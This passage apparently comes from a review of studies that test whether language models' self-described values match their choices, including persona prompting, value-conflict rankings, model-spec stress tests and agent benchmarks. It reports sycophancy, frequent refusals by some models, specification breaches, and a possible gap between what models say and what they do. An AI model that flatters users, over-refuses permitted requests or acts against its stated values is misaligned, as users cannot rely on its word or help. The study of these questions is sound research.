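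In people, traits such as self-control are linked to behaviour such as risk-taking. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction researchers expect in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Among all links, significant or not, 68% were in the expected direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

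Part of this test was very hard to pass. The researchers ran each model 27 times, varying the prompt, temperature and random seed, and checked whether its trait scores were linked to its behaviour across those runs. This is like testing whether a woman gambles more on days when she rates herself as slightly more outgoing. A model with a perfectly stable trait could fail because its scores would barely change from run to run.

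The next experiment avoided this problem by deliberately changing the self-reports. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable. In one analysis, when a self-rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the answer came from the agreeable persona were about 50 times higher. One standard deviation more sycophancy raised those odds by only about 3%, which was indistinguishable from no effect. One version of the persona prompt had a small but detectable effect on sycophancy. Telling models to have more self-control had no consistent effect on how many risks they took.

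Sycophancy may be a poor test of agreeableness, since an agreeable person can still stick to their view of a moral dilemma. But the experiment is good evidence that a model's description of itself can change a lot while its behaviour hardly changes. This finding may not apply to self-descriptions that come from training, because the researchers changed only the prompt.

### What wins when values collide

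Researchers can also ignore what a model says about itself and work out its priorities from its choices. Chen and colleagues sorted the values in their Reddit dilemmas into four groups: growth, security, achievement and connection. For each pair of groups, they calculated a winning rate:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{times the model chose } i \text{ over } j}{\text{dilemmas that set } i \text{ against } j}$$

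A group's overall score is the average of its three win rates. If growth beats security in 55% of their dilemmas, achievement in 50% and connection in 60%, it scores 0.55. Each opponent counts equally, so facing a weak opponent more often doesn't raise a group's score. To check whether the order was due to luck, the researchers recalculated the scores 1,000 times, each time on a new random sample of the original dilemmas.

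Connection, which covers care for others and commitment to them, came last for all three models. Growth beat security overall, but growth and achievement were too close to separate. Security did better in dilemmas from a women's advice forum than in those about careers, while growth did worse.

Connection came last, even though models usually rate benevolence highly on questionnaires. The two results may be compatible, because people who ask strangers about a friendship are often having trouble with it. "Commitment" may mean staying close to someone who treats them badly, and a caring friend might advise against that too. We would need people's choices in the same dilemmas to know whether the models give connection too little weight.

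Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, produced conflicts on a much larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations, and had models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They also added versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

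Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. For each request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), which the researchers used to score the answers. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5. The standard deviation is 1.5 if, for example, six models score 5 and six score 2.

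The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. When a user asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI's models tended to emphasize efficiency, Gemini 2.5 Pro emotional depth, and Claude models ethical responsibility. Claude models also refused up to seven times as often as the others, though they usually explained why and suggested alternatives. Refusing sacrifices some helpfulness, so a refusal is better evidence that a model prioritizes ethics than an answer that only mentions ethics.

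Claude Opus 4 named the values that made each model's answer distinctive, so these results don't show which values each model ranks highest. A value that all twelve models put first wouldn't appear. Claude was also the source of the original values and did much of the judging, which may have affected the comparison.

The study also tested OpenAI's models against the company's published specification, which describes how they should behave. Three models acting as judges flagged the answers of all five OpenAI models as breaches or possible breaches on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly with each other. Some of the trouble came from the specification itself. Its instruction to assume that users mean well can clash with its safety rules when a request might come from either a researcher or a criminal. So the values a developer writes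 down may also fail to predict what its models do, because the document doesn't always settle which value comes first.

### Models that act with tools

In these studies, models mostly had to pick an option or write a reply. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents, which use software tools, look at the results and decide what to do next. They built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks, each with a conflict between two values that the instructions don't mention. If an agent organising a surprise party for a colleague found his home address in a confidential staff file, whether it used the address would be evidence of how it weighs privacy, even though nobody had mentioned privacy.

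Each task came with two sample solutions, one favouring each value, which psychologists had checked. A language model then scored the agent's actions against a checklist. To turn these scores into a ranking, the researchers fitted a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every value a strength $\theta$:

$$P(v \text{ beats } u) = \frac{\theta_v}{\theta_v+\theta_u}$$

If security has a strength of 6, privacy 2 and pleasure 1, security should beat privacy in 75% of conflicts and pleasure in 86%, and privacy should beat pleasure in 67%. The method can rank two values that rarely conflict with each other by comparing how often each beats other values. But it produces a ranking even when an agent chooses at random, so a ranking doesn't prove that the agent has priorities.

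The fourteen models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had fairly similar profiles. On Schwartz's ten values, they scored highest for security, self-direction and universalism, and lowest for hedonism, stimulation and benevolence. Models also score high for self-direction and universalism on questionnaires. The low score for benevolence is surprising, because models that answer in text usually place it near the top.

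The low score for benevolence probably doesn't mean that models become unkind when they act. The benchmark also includes other lists of values, each with its own tasks. On one list, family loyalty scored highest and concern for others came third, and both overlap heavily with benevolence. Benevolence may therefore have scored badly because of the particular tasks that tested it.

Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks. They report that a model's priorities differed strikingly between the two formats, which suggests that we can't infer an agent's priorities from its multiple-choice answers. But the agent tasks require the model to notice the conflict, because they don't lay out the options as the multiple-choice questions do. An agent that uses the home address may prioritize privacy but have missed the conflict.

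Agents also depend on a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. When the researchers moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a basic harness to one called OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh place to second among Schwartz's values. They argue that changing the harness can matter as much as switching to a different family of models, but their comparison exaggerates the harness's relative effect. They compared changes in single values, most of which exceeded one point, with differences of 0.33 to 1.25 points between models' averages over many values. Averages naturally vary less than single values. Models could also differ widely on a single value, such as purity, on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.4 and Grok 4.20 scored 3.3.

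### Why might statements and choices come apart?

One explanation is that a model may have learned what a decent assistant says about itself, while something unrelated determines its choices. Han and colleagues' persona experiment supports this, as does the gap between utilities and behaviour in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. But GPT-4o mini's choices conflicted with its statements about half as often as they would have if this were the whole explanation.

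Another possibility is that the action task measures something other than the value. This seems the best explanation for much of the gap in *Knowing But Not Doing*, where people and models made nearly the same choices on average, and for some of the conflicts that Shen and colleagues found. It also fits benevolence's low score in *Agent-ValueBench*. But it can be used to excuse any result, because someone who is sure that models are benevolent can always find fault with a task whose results suggest otherwise. Researchers could make the explanation testable only by saying in advance which tasks count as acting on a value, ideally after checking that people who hold the value behave differently on them from people who don't.

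Other instructions may also override the value. Such overrides can't easily explain the gaps in the direct comparisons, because those prompts mostly asked the model to choose. They matter much more for models in use, which have to follow instructions from both the company that deploys them and the user.

Dong and colleagues found that this effect can be strong. They gave each of three agents a new order for five moral values, as different as possible from its usual order. With an ordinary prompt, an average of 1.3 values landed in the requested position. A random order would average one, so the prompt had little effect. When the researchers put the order in a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness, the average rose to 3.7 with the best harness for each agent. In the harness Codex, GPT-5.4 followed the requested order exactly.

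That doesn't mean GPT-5.4 had no priorities before. A generous bank clerk will still turn down a loan if the bank's rules require it. We would learn more from measuring how hard a value is to override, for example by checking whether an agent needs stronger instructions to act unfairly than to act less adventurously.

### Experiments that could separate them

Researchers could train a model to endorse a value in its statements and then watch what it does. Suppose they trained a model on thousands of statements about the importance of security, with no examples of advice or action. The explanations predict different results:

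| Explanation | Effect of the training on choices | Gap on different tasks | Gap without competing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated values are only talk | None | Present in all of them | Stays the same |
| The task measures something else | Visible on some tasks | Present in some of them | Stays the same |
| Other instructions override the value | Visible when nothing competes | Present wherever the instructions apply | Shrinks |

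The experiment would also need a second model, trained on the same number of statements about something unrelated, in case any extra training makes a model more cautious.

None of the three direct comparisons included this kind of training. Arora and colleagues did part of the experiment when they trained values into models, which changed how often the models refused harmful requests. But their training examples were whole answers to users, which may have taught the behaviour directly. They also measured the values that models expressed in essays, not the ones the models endorsed when asked.

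The most convincing result would be a change in a task that doesn't resemble the training. If the model trained on statements about security began recommending the permanent job to our student, it might only be repeating a theme from its training. That explanation would be much less plausible if the model also began backing up files before deleting them, without anyone mentioning security.
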